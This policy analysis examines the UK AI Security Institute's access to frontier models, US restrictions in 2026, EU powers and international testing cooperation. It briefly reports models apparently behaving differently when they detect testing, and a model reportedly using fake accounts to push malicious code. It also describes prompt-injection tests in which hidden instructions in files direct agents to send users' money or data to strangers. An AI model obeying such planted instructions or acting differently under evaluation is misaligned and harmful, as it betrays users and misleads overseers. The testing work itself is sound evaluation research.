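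A company that wants British business has a reason to keep British ministers happy, but the evidence that companies share models for this reason is circumstantial. The memoranda that mention AISI also cover selling AI to public services and building data centres. About a year after signing its memorandum, Anthropic was chosen to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and described the work as building on that memorandum. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave about £5.6m to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI under human control. That was about a fifth of the project's total. None of this proves that the companies share models to win contracts, and the memoranda rule out any effect on procurement.

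Some people suspect that the companies want to head off stricter rules. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argues this from the companies' incentives, without direct evidence. The closest thing to evidence comes from America, where OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks for a single national regime in which the federal government leads testing through a stronger CAISI. OpenAI evidently prefers one expert tester to different rules in every state, but this preference about how regulation is organised tells us little about why it works with AISI.

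The companies' cooperation helps to hold off a British law, whether or not they intend it to. When Narayan was asked about legislation in July, he pointed to the access AISI already had. If the companies cooperate partly because they fear a law, British ministers weaken their own position whenever they rule one out.

### Proposals for a legal right of access

Labour once sounded keener on legislation. According to ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AISI to become an independent regulator, Kyle said the party would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, and the government later promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The government has not written either promise into law.

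In his July 2026 evidence, Narayan said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. The next month, he told Reuters that ministers would look at regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, and in November MPs on another committee set out what such a bill might need to cover.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no statutory power to get access to models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The MPs praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access before launch, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A right to test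 models would be of limited use if developers could still release them regardless of the results.

The government wants international agreement first, including the Manchester Compact it hopes to negotiate next year. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). But Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister's plans still leave Britain free to bring in protections before the international talks finish.

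AISI isn't asking for the power either. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to help the industry agree on good practice. AISI would find it hard to say anything else while it depends on those developers for access.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union already has some of the powers that AISI lacks. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to supply documents and information. If these don't settle whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's interface, or to the source code. A developer that refuses can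 be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties on developers of these models began to apply a year later. The Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will do so.

These powers mainly concern models on the European market. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model or have to submit each new one for testing first. AISI's voluntary arrangement has therefore given Britain earlier access than the Act gives the EU. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and with the cyber safeguards off, whereas the Commission would normally have to wait until the model was on sale and then justify its request for access. The EU's advantage is that a developer can't lawfully refuse such a request.

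European officials have had to negotiate for access even though they have a law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, The Next Web reported. This didn't really test the Act's powers, which belong to the Commission and were only weeks old. But AISI had tested the first Mythos model in April without any legal power, and apparently with less trouble.

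### Would compulsion backfire?

Reynolds objected that if Britain legislated, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also argued that rules are no use to a country with nobody to regulate. There are two possible losses here: British customers might lose the products or get them late, and AISI might lose its early access to the models.

The first fear is reasonable, since Meta held back some of its models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. Business Quarter notes that British organisations increasingly rent AI from foreign companies through subscriptions and cloud services, so a missing model could affect many industries at once. But Britain is a large market for AI, and a company that stayed away would lose its British customers to rivals.

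In the invented example from earlier, sharing a model with AISI after the warning from Washington left the developer £2m worse off, so it refused. If Parliament made an AISI test a condition of selling the model in Britain, where the developer earns £1m a month, it could still share the model early and lose £2m. Or it could launch in America on schedule, give AISI the finished product and open in Britain a month later, which would cost it only £1m. It would choose the delay, so British customers would wait a month and AISI would get the model only after the American launch.

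That would defeat much of the purpose of early testing. Parliament could close this loophole by banning the sale of any model that AISI hadn't seen before its first release anywhere. The developer would then stand to lose £12m a year and would find it cheaper to share the model. But Britain would have to be willing to enforce the ban. If the developer still refused, perhaps because the US government had told it to, British hospitals and banks would have to do without a model that their competitors abroad could use. The developer would know that a government might well back down.

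Officials also worry that a new regulator could make AISI lose early access to American tools, according to Constantin, who cites the Guardian. The worry is reasonable. Anthropic gave AISI details of weaknesses in its own filters, and a company may be less willing to do that if the recipient can fine it. Its lawyers might insist on checking every document first. If a law required "access to the model", a developer could comply by supplying only a login, without prototypes or weekly meetings. Parliament would find it hard to write those into a statute, since what testers need changes from one model to the next. Even the basic duty is hard to define because, as eWeek notes, lawmakers would have to decide whether a test covers only the model or also the tools and permissions that turn it into an agent.

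The usual reply is that companies can withdraw their goodwill, and the Mythos 5.1 episode shows that this risk is real. Reynolds compares the risks of a law with the access Britain has now, but a fair comparison would also count the risk of losing that access without a law. A statutory minimum also needn't replace the voluntary work. A separate regulator could enforce a basic duty to provide each model for testing, while AISI stayed out of enforcement and kept negotiating for further access. Companies might still be more guarded, especially if AISI's findings could reach the regulator, so the law would have to say what AISI could pass on.

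Under Narayan's plan to legislate if the voluntary system fails, Britain would start work on a bill just after losing the access it wanted to protect, and the bill would take months to pass. Parliament could instead pass a reserve power now, which ministers could bring into force if a company stopped cooperating. Companies would then have a reason beyond goodwill to cooperate with AISI. The power would worry them less than an immediate duty, but it would probably also achieve less, because they might doubt that ministers would ever use it, a doubt that Reynolds's interview can only have strengthened.

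### How far British law reaches

Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, pointed out in answer to Reynolds. The MPs described the American and Chinese companies that make most of the leading models as beyond Britain's jurisdiction, but that is true only of much of what the companies do, and their sales in Britain fall within it. Parliament could require a test before a company offers a model to British customers, and fine companies that ignore the rule. It could also regulate the users, for instance by telling banks or power companies to run only models that AISI had examined.

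The government is also a customer of AI companies, so it could write access for AISI into its contracts without waiting for a new Act, and a court would enforce those terms. A company might accept this for the model it was supplying, but would be unlikely to promise access to every future model in return for one public service contract.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. The law could bind British companies that offer them as a service, but it couldn't stop people from downloading weights that a Chinese company had put online.

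British law is weakest over unreleased models, where early access matters most. Such a model may exist only on servers in America, controlled by American staff. Parliament could require a company to provide the model, and a British court could order its London office to comply, but that office may have no way to get it. A condition on sales would also do little about a model that a developer uses only internally. This gap may be getting more serious, because AISI says risks are now emerging earlier, while developers are still building their systems.

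An American order could stop a company from obeying a British access law, even if the company wanted to comply. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Mythos and Fable for all users in response to an American order that barred foreigners from using them. Later that month it said the US government would let it release Mythos 5 only to selected American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If Britain had had an access law and the US had refused to make an exception, Anthropic would have had to break one country's rules. Britain could have fined it or shut it out of the British market, but neither penalty would have given AISI access to the model.

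## How Washington can close British access

The June order had legal force, but in September 2026 the White House seems to have kept new American models away from AISI just by asking companies to wait. The public learned of the request and its withdrawal mostly from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters, so parts of the story remain uncertain.

### September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched a single model in two versions. Anyone could buy Fable 5.1, which has strict safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is meant for vetted security and biology professionals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as "only available to a set of US organizations" for now. AISI had not received the model before the launch. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before.

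The American customer list doesn't explain this, because customers get a model after its launch and testers need it before then. Anthropic did use some outside testers, including the research group METR, according to its *System Card* (2026).

AISI could still buy access to Fable 5.1 on launch day, like any other customer. But Fable's safeguards pass requests for attack code to Anthropic's weaker Opus models, so a tester trying to measure Fable's hacking skill would often have measured that of an Opus model. When Anthropic tested Fable with those safeguards off, it found the strongest hacking ability of any model it had released. AISI therefore missed the version without safeguards, which it was best equipped to test.

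Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested in advance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. So within one week AISI had early access to OpenAI's most capable hacking model but not to Anthropic's. If Washington had already made its request, either the request didn't cover OpenAI or American officials had finished with Astra.

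News of the Mythos 5.1 decision came out about a week after the launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not say whether AISI had seen this model.

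On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

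*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the three models released on 22 September. That is plausible, but neither company has confirmed that all three were released without AISI testing them first. The models were also on sale by the time Politico published, so AISI could at least test the public versions.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision.

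The episode lasted an estimated 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the first model withheld. Accounts often give 17 days, but that is the gap between the two newspaper reports. The exact length is uncertain because we don't know when the White House made the request or when it changed its mind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House acted in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If that explains why the model was withheld from launch, the White House must have acted on launch day, 1 September. Anthropic may instead have held the model back on its own initiative, or after an earlier conversation that nobody has reported.

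### The reasons Washington gave

A senior official gave Politico two reasons: "Because they're American companies", and because the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) linked the request to the administration's wider worries about what increasingly capable models could do to cybersecurity.

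The security argument makes sense for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Any government that has the model can look for flaws in the programs American agencies use, and those agencies may want to fix them first. Britain is a close intelligence ally, but AISI often tests models with the safeguards off and works with Britain's cyber defence agency. Officials in Washington may therefore see letting AISI test the model as much like letting the British government use it.

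However, this argument justifies only a delay. The ownership argument will still apply after the review ends, because Anthropic will remain an American company.

Delaying British access could do much of the damage of refusing it. In early June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. If American officials used the first 25 days, AISI could still measure hacking skill in the last five, since its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took four days. But its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took months, because OpenAI had to repair each weakness before AISI could attack again. If American officials always tested first, AISI could still warn people about new models but would have much less chance to help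 fix them.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have complied so far. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

### How old was the policy?

The official also told Politico that American review had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing American models early, from the joint tests of late 2024 to Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

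The claim could be true in a weaker sense. An American-first rule lets Britain test second, and American officials may have finished testing each of those models before AISI started, though the joint tests of 2024 are evidence against this.

The official may also have meant a recent policy. On 4 August the administration met technology leaders to settle a pre-release security review for closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). That policy would have been seven weeks old when the official spoke and would have covered only a handful of models, so the claim could be accurate but weak evidence of how Washington had treated AISI before.

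British officials hadn't seen the details of the rule, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish them. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported growing unease about this secrecy and British fears that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. AISI can't plan its work around a rule it hasn't seen. A good test takes months to build, and AISI may finish one before learning that it won't get access to the model the test was meant for.

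### Why access came back

The reason for the reversal is unknown. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, gives none, and neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters's request for comment. The only clue is in Butcher's summary of the Telegraph, which says the administration restored access after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. That would explain how Britain made its case, but not why Washington agreed.

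American agencies may have finished securing their systems and no longer needed the request. They may have wanted AISI's findings, or the companies may have asked for its help. Reuters treats the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work, and notes that two days earlier Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. If the administration was changing its approach to safety generally, AISI may have benefited for reasons that had little to do with its own merits.

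Butcher includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again, although the reports of the September request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The restriction may have been wider than those reports suggested, or the Telegraph may have been listing AISI's usual partners. If Google was covered, its written promise of "priority technical access" didn't keep Britain's access open.

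The clearest evidence of renewed access is that OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra, with the cyber safeguards off, before its release in November. The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and newer models, but doesn't establish that AISI had any of them before launch. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that vetted organisations can apply to use the model. The page doesn't mention AISI, but a product page has little reason to list government testers.

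It's also unclear whether American officials still see models first. Reuters says developers can now share models with AISI before release, but they could still show each model to the American government several weeks before AISI gets it.

### From joint testing to approved lists

British access developed under a friendlier arrangement, the 2024 partnership between the British and American institutes. It covered joint testing, shared research and staff exchanges, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, a few months after Britain renamed its own institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes both bodies as now focused only on security risks.

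CAISI has since become more important to American policy. It inherited the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements had also been updated. It called the new interest in testing a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

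But CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, wasn't the office that asked companies to keep models from AISI. In July 2026, while the two institutes were jointly assessing the Chinese model Kimi K3, the White House was already taking more control over American models. AISI's good relations with CAISI's testers gave it little protection against more senior officials.

The administration's control grew quickly after the executive order in June, which said that the voluntary process would not become a licensing system. Within weeks, the government had imposed the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over concerns that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic probably withdrew the models from everyone because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. On 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable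 5 had returned with a new filter, which blocked the jailbreak behind the controls more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic had been extending its Mythos programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. When it restored access to Mythos 5, it at first did so only for American organisations.

The cyber office behind the September request had made a similar one to OpenAI in June. Together with the White House science office, it asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed, although its executives said the voluntary process in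 Trump's order didn't exist yet.

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding who could use the newest models. One person said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said any testing was voluntary. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reported that the approval requirement covered the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak.

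These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company may be legally free to refuse a request, but since June it has known that the government can take its best product off the market, so officials don't need to repeat the threat each time. In the earlier inequality, P, the expected penalty for cooperating with Britain, had probably turned from negative to positive.

American controls also affect Britain as a customer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in July that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. If the Americans restrict access for both testing and general use at once, ministers may have to choose which to lobby for, and the needs of British banks and hospitals may seem more urgent than those of officials who want to test the models.

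### Permission or appreciation

The episode may show that AISI has early access to American models only while Washington allows it. A request was apparently enough to close that access, Britain had no contract it could enforce, and it seems to have responded mainly by lobbying. An alliance does not guarantee access, as Britain found in 1946 when the United States cut off nuclear cooperation.

The more hopeful reading is that Washington relented because American officials or companies value British testing. Forty days is quick for a dispute between governments, and OpenAI gave AISI deep access again within about a month of the reversal, though it could have used the interruption as an excuse to stop. CAISI also stood to lose a partnership that lets it learn from British research.

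AISI's results can also serve as a check on a developer's own account. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but according to XenoSpectrum they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Without AISI, the public might have heard only Anthropic's view. But a second opinion may be more useful to the public than to Anthropic, so it isn't clear that the company would lobby to keep it.

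If Kelly is right about the September models, AISI missed early access to four models in those forty days, and the companies launched all of them anyway. This suggests that the companies can do without AISI for a few weeks, but not necessarily indefinitely, because the flaws AISI would have found may take longer to cause trouble.

Both readings can be true because they concern different questions: who decides on access, and what the Americans would lose by keeping it closed. The evidence on the first is strong, since Washington both closed the access and reopened it. Britain's leverage depends on the second, and the reversal is weak evidence there, because reopening access required so little of Washington that it might have done so just to be polite.

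The reversal is only weak evidence that Washington values AISI's work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a reversal within six weeks was 80% if Washington valued the work and 50% if it only wanted to please an ally. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now raise the probability of the first from 50% to about 62%.

A record of who asked for the reversal would be better evidence. If OpenAI, Anthropic or CAISI pressed the White House to let AISI back in, they probably valued its tests. If such lobbying was eight times as likely when the Americans valued AISI's work as when they didn't, evidence of it would raise the 62% to about 93%. What Britain offered in return would also matter. If Narayan promised something unrelated to testing, such as a favourable line on regulation, that promise may have secured permission instead of AISI's tests.

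Washington's treatment of other allies would also help show whether British expertise made a difference. If Washington restored early access for AISI alone, that expertise probably played a part, but if it relaxed the rules for every friendly government, AISI may simply have benefited along with the rest. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, so the White House evidently wasn't blocking all testing by foreign governments. But Mythos 5 had been out since June, and the dispute with Britain was about new models.

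The best test will be whether the Americans give something up to keep AISI involved. A developer might postpone a profitable launch because AISI asked for two more weeks with a dangerous model, or Washington might let AISI start work before American officials had completed their own review. If the White House instead asks companies to hold back the next alarming model, and they do so without complaint, the October reversal will look more like a favour.

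## What Britain gains from the network of institutes

The network gives Britain a say in how other governments test AI, but no claim on companies' models. When the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI, AISI was the official coordinator of this international network of ten government testing bodies, and its American counterpart was a member. Britain's say in testing could outlast its access to any one company's models, but it is a weaker kind of influence.

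### From San Francisco to Seoul

Governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network there, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, an American think tank. Germany and Italy had signed the statement and were possible members, but in September the United States announced that Kenya would take the last place.

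The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the change reflected new priorities. In 2024 the members had said they wanted a common understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they committed to the science of measurement, which ministers presented mainly as a way to build the trust people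 need before they adopt AI.

The same announcement made Britain Network Coordinator. AISI has since called this its role "in 2026", so the post may last only a year. But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits America's CAISI with founding the network and mentions Britain only in the list of members. It adds that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

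The members have mostly produced advice under British coordination. In February 2026 they published a list of principles in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should state a test's purpose, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and say how uncertain the results are. They couldn't agree on how flexible a standard template for test reports should be. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first detailed guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

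### A forum without powers

The network can't give orders to companies or to its own members. Its published documents describe no common budget, permanent staff or voting procedure. At the launch, American officials announced more than $11m for research on AI-generated content. But according to NIST's fact sheet, this was the sum of separate pledges from the United States, Australia, South Korea and several charitable funders, with none listed from Britain.

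Membership doesn't bring early access to models either. The first two joint tests each used an open-weight model, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Testing Exercise Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Any member could have downloaded those models by itself. If OpenAI shows AISI an unreleased model, the network's arrangements don't entitle Kenya or Japan to see it too.

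China is not a member of the network. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment calls China's self-described counterpart to the institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as a way for China to take part in international discussions after the network had left it out. China looks unlikely to join while the United States is a member, since one of CAISI's stated aims in the network is to "counter authoritarian influence".

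Members can still test Chinese open-weight models, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. But China has little reason to accept results from methods it didn't help write. That will matter if Britain wants China to join an agreement based on such tests.

### One test in nine languages

The network's third joint exercise, in 2025, was its largest at the time. Every member except the United States took part, according to *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

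Singapore's institute led one half, on whether AI agents leak private information or help with fraud. It tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Two other models judged how the agents behaved, and staff at the institutes judged this separately.

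The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. The judge models disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, so governments can't yet leave marking such tests to software.

The members' knowledge of languages and local conditions improved the test. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, and the Hindi version replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money so that the tasks would make sense in India. Canada's institute, which handled Farsi, noticed that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that they were just worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, and predicted that they would become less safe as their Farsi improved, a risk that a tester who looked only at the scores might have missed.

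The scores are rough. The larger model passed 57% of the English tasks and 47% of the Farsi ones, but with 156 tasks, each run once, a gap of that size could be partly luck. Translation mistakes added to the uncertainty. Sometimes a translator changed a name in a task but not in the software tool that the agent needed to complete it.

AISI led the other half of the exercise, on hacking, and ran the tests with the Australian institute and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the AI Office's part. The three institutes tested two open-weight models on two public sets of exercises, Cybench and Intercode. They all began with the same settings, and then each changed different ones to see what affected the results. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

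Most of the changes made little difference. For example, letting a model process twice as much text produced almost no extra successes. Some failures were the testers' fault. In one exercise, they told the models to open encrypt.txt when the file was called encrypt.py, which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail.

Afterwards the participants proposed that testers try out settings on a few tasks before a full run, set the limit on a model's text high enough that raising it wouldn't help, and check that every task can be solved. This is sensible advice, but testers will have to keep updating the numbers they use. The old limit was generous for the models of 2025, though AISI has since found that higher limits change how capable newer models appear.

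The write-up also swaps two models' results in its list of key findings. The detailed analysis shows that Model E got worse when the testers made its choices more random, while Model F hardly changed. AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake. The advice to tune settings for each model holds either way, but a government that relied on the summary would be wrong about both models.

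### Why comparable methods matter

For several governments to act on one test result, each needs to believe that its own testers would have got much the same answer. The network's first exercise showed that they might not. In the autumn of 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in America's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

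The three institutes shared their code and records to find out why. They had used different methods to pick out the final answer from the model's text and set different limits on how long it could reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

A reading test produced a larger gap, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the American institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The Americans had put more work into their instructions and, unlike the others, had asked the model to reason step by step.

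If the test had measured a dangerous skill and the three governments had agreed to restrict any model scoring above 80, America would have restricted this model, while Britain and Singapore would have allowed it. A developer who wanted a low score could have gone to whichever institute was worst at drawing out a model's abilities.

*Best Practice* (2026), the guidance that the network (now called NAAIMES for short) completed in July, is meant to prevent this. It says that testers who compare models should always mark the models' answers in the same way, but needn't always use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another. Testers can adjust their prompts on some tasks, but should keep the rest unseen for the final score. Two competent institutes could still get different results, since one may be better at writing prompts, but each could check the other's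 records to see why.

So far, though, the members have written common methods for automated tests that use existing sets of questions, the area where Britain has least to teach them. Their guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how models tend to behave, and the design of new tests, which make up most of AISI's best-known work. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next, which would suit Britain better.

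AISI led the work of turning the members' discussions into guidance, so Britain helped to organise a common standard, but that standard rests largely on an American text. The guidance draws on AISI's advice about bringing out a model's full ability, but the existing document it relies on most is NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI drafted and NIST opened to public comment until the end of March 2026.

Secrecy limits how closely the members can work together. Canada's institute has argued that testers should be as open as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. The institutes settled their dispute over the maths scores by reading each other's records, but they couldn't all read the records of a classified weapons test.

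### Inspect and the power of defaults

AISI's most widely shared product is probably Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which it released in 2024. A tester writes a task, which combines a set of problems with instructions for running and marking them. The task's solver controls how the model works on each problem, its scorer marks the answer, and Inspect saves a log.

For the school maths test, each problem would come with its correct answer. The solver would send the problem to the model, ask it to reason step by step and stop it if it went on too long. The scorer would find the final number in the reply and compare it with the correct one. The disagreement between Singapore and the others in 2024 came from these two steps, and the institutes traced it by reading records like those in Inspect's logs.

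A hacking test needs a more complex solver. The solver gives the model tools, such as a command line on a sealed-off computer, and lets it keep working until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The scorer checks whether the model has found a piece of text hidden on the target machine. The log records each command, so testers can see whether the model broke in, cheated or failed because of a misnamed file. They can run the same task on another model by changing a setting.

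The network used both Inspect and Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore, in the pilot. For the hacking half of the third exercise, AISI suggested code to translate different models' messages and commands into Inspect's standard form. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's in-house tools.

AISI's testing program, Inspect, gives it some influence over how people test AI, because busy testers tend to keep a program's default settings. If Inspect's standard scorer accepts "42" but not "forty-two", every institute that uses it will mark "forty-two" wrong, probably without discussing the choice. Each new test for Inspect also makes it more useful to other testers, and AISI decides which changes go into the official version.

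But Inspect is open-source, so users can copy it, alter it and stop following AISI's version whenever they like. If AISI demanded something in return for future updates, other governments could keep their existing copies and jointly hire, say, five engineers to maintain them. At £100,000 each, the engineers would cost £500,000 a year in total, and the governments would sensibly refuse any demand that cost them more. Users might stay with AISI for years because its version is good, which would give Britain influence but very little leverage.

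They also have an alternative to Inspect. Singapore ran its half of the third exercise on Moonshot, and the network's guidance recommends both programs. A shared program also doesn't settle the hardest questions. Two governments could run the same test in Inspect, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to release.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, the review of evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley, gives Britain a second route to technical influence. Yoshua Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises what researchers know about advanced AI and its risks, but doesn't recommend policies. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD named experts to advise on the first edition. China was one of those countries, so the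 report reaches a government that the network doesn't.

As the report's secretariat, AISI organises the work and supports the writers. This puts British officials in regular contact with leading scientists and with governments that have no testing body of their own. It may also help AISI notice early which questions about the evidence worry other governments.

However, Bengio and the other writers are independent and decide what goes in the report. If AISI tried to slant it, the report would lose much of its value to other governments, and Britain would lose the credit for supporting it. Another country could also pay for the secretariat, and the UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI. So the report probably helps Britain's reputation more than its leverage.

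### What the network adds to British leverage

Most members gain testing skill from the network but can offer Britain less in access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that other countries often set up their institutes with British help. A new institute can use Inspect, copy AISI's methods and learn from its mistakes, which saves a good deal of time and money. In return, these partners help AISI with languages and local knowledge, as in the third exercise, but none can give it access to an unreleased American model.

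Britain might have some leverage over a small institute that relied on its training. It could ask mainly for political support, such as backing for a British proposal at an international meeting. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. The Prime Minister's offer of AISI's help to other countries fits this idea. But members can also work together without Britain. Singapore AISI and South Korea's institute jointly tested agents on 12 everyday office and customer service tasks, and found that an agent could finish its task correctly and still mishandle private data.

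The European Union is the partner most likely to give the network's methods legal weight. Developers can sign its code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code requires their evaluations to be valid and reproducible. European officials would decide whether to treat the network's guidance as a good way to meet that requirement. If they did, companies would have a reason to follow methods that AISI had helped to write.

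The United States has the most to offer the network, but it also decides whether AISI gets early access to American models. It can take part in the network's technical work through CAISI even while the White House restricts Britain's access. If it left, the other nine members could continue that work with open-weight models, but AISI would lose one of its regular contacts with the government whose permission it needs.

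Common methods could even make AISI easier to replace. But an agreement to accept AISI's results would make its tests more valuable to developers. In the earlier example, AISI's test was worth £10m to a developer and the best substitute £4m, which left the developer £3m better off after the costs of working with AISI. If all ten members agreed to accept AISI's results, and this saved the developer £5m in repeated tests, AISI's test would be worth £15m and the developer would gain £8m. The developer would then share its model even if Washington threatened it with an expected penalty of £5m, which was enough to make it refuse in the original example.

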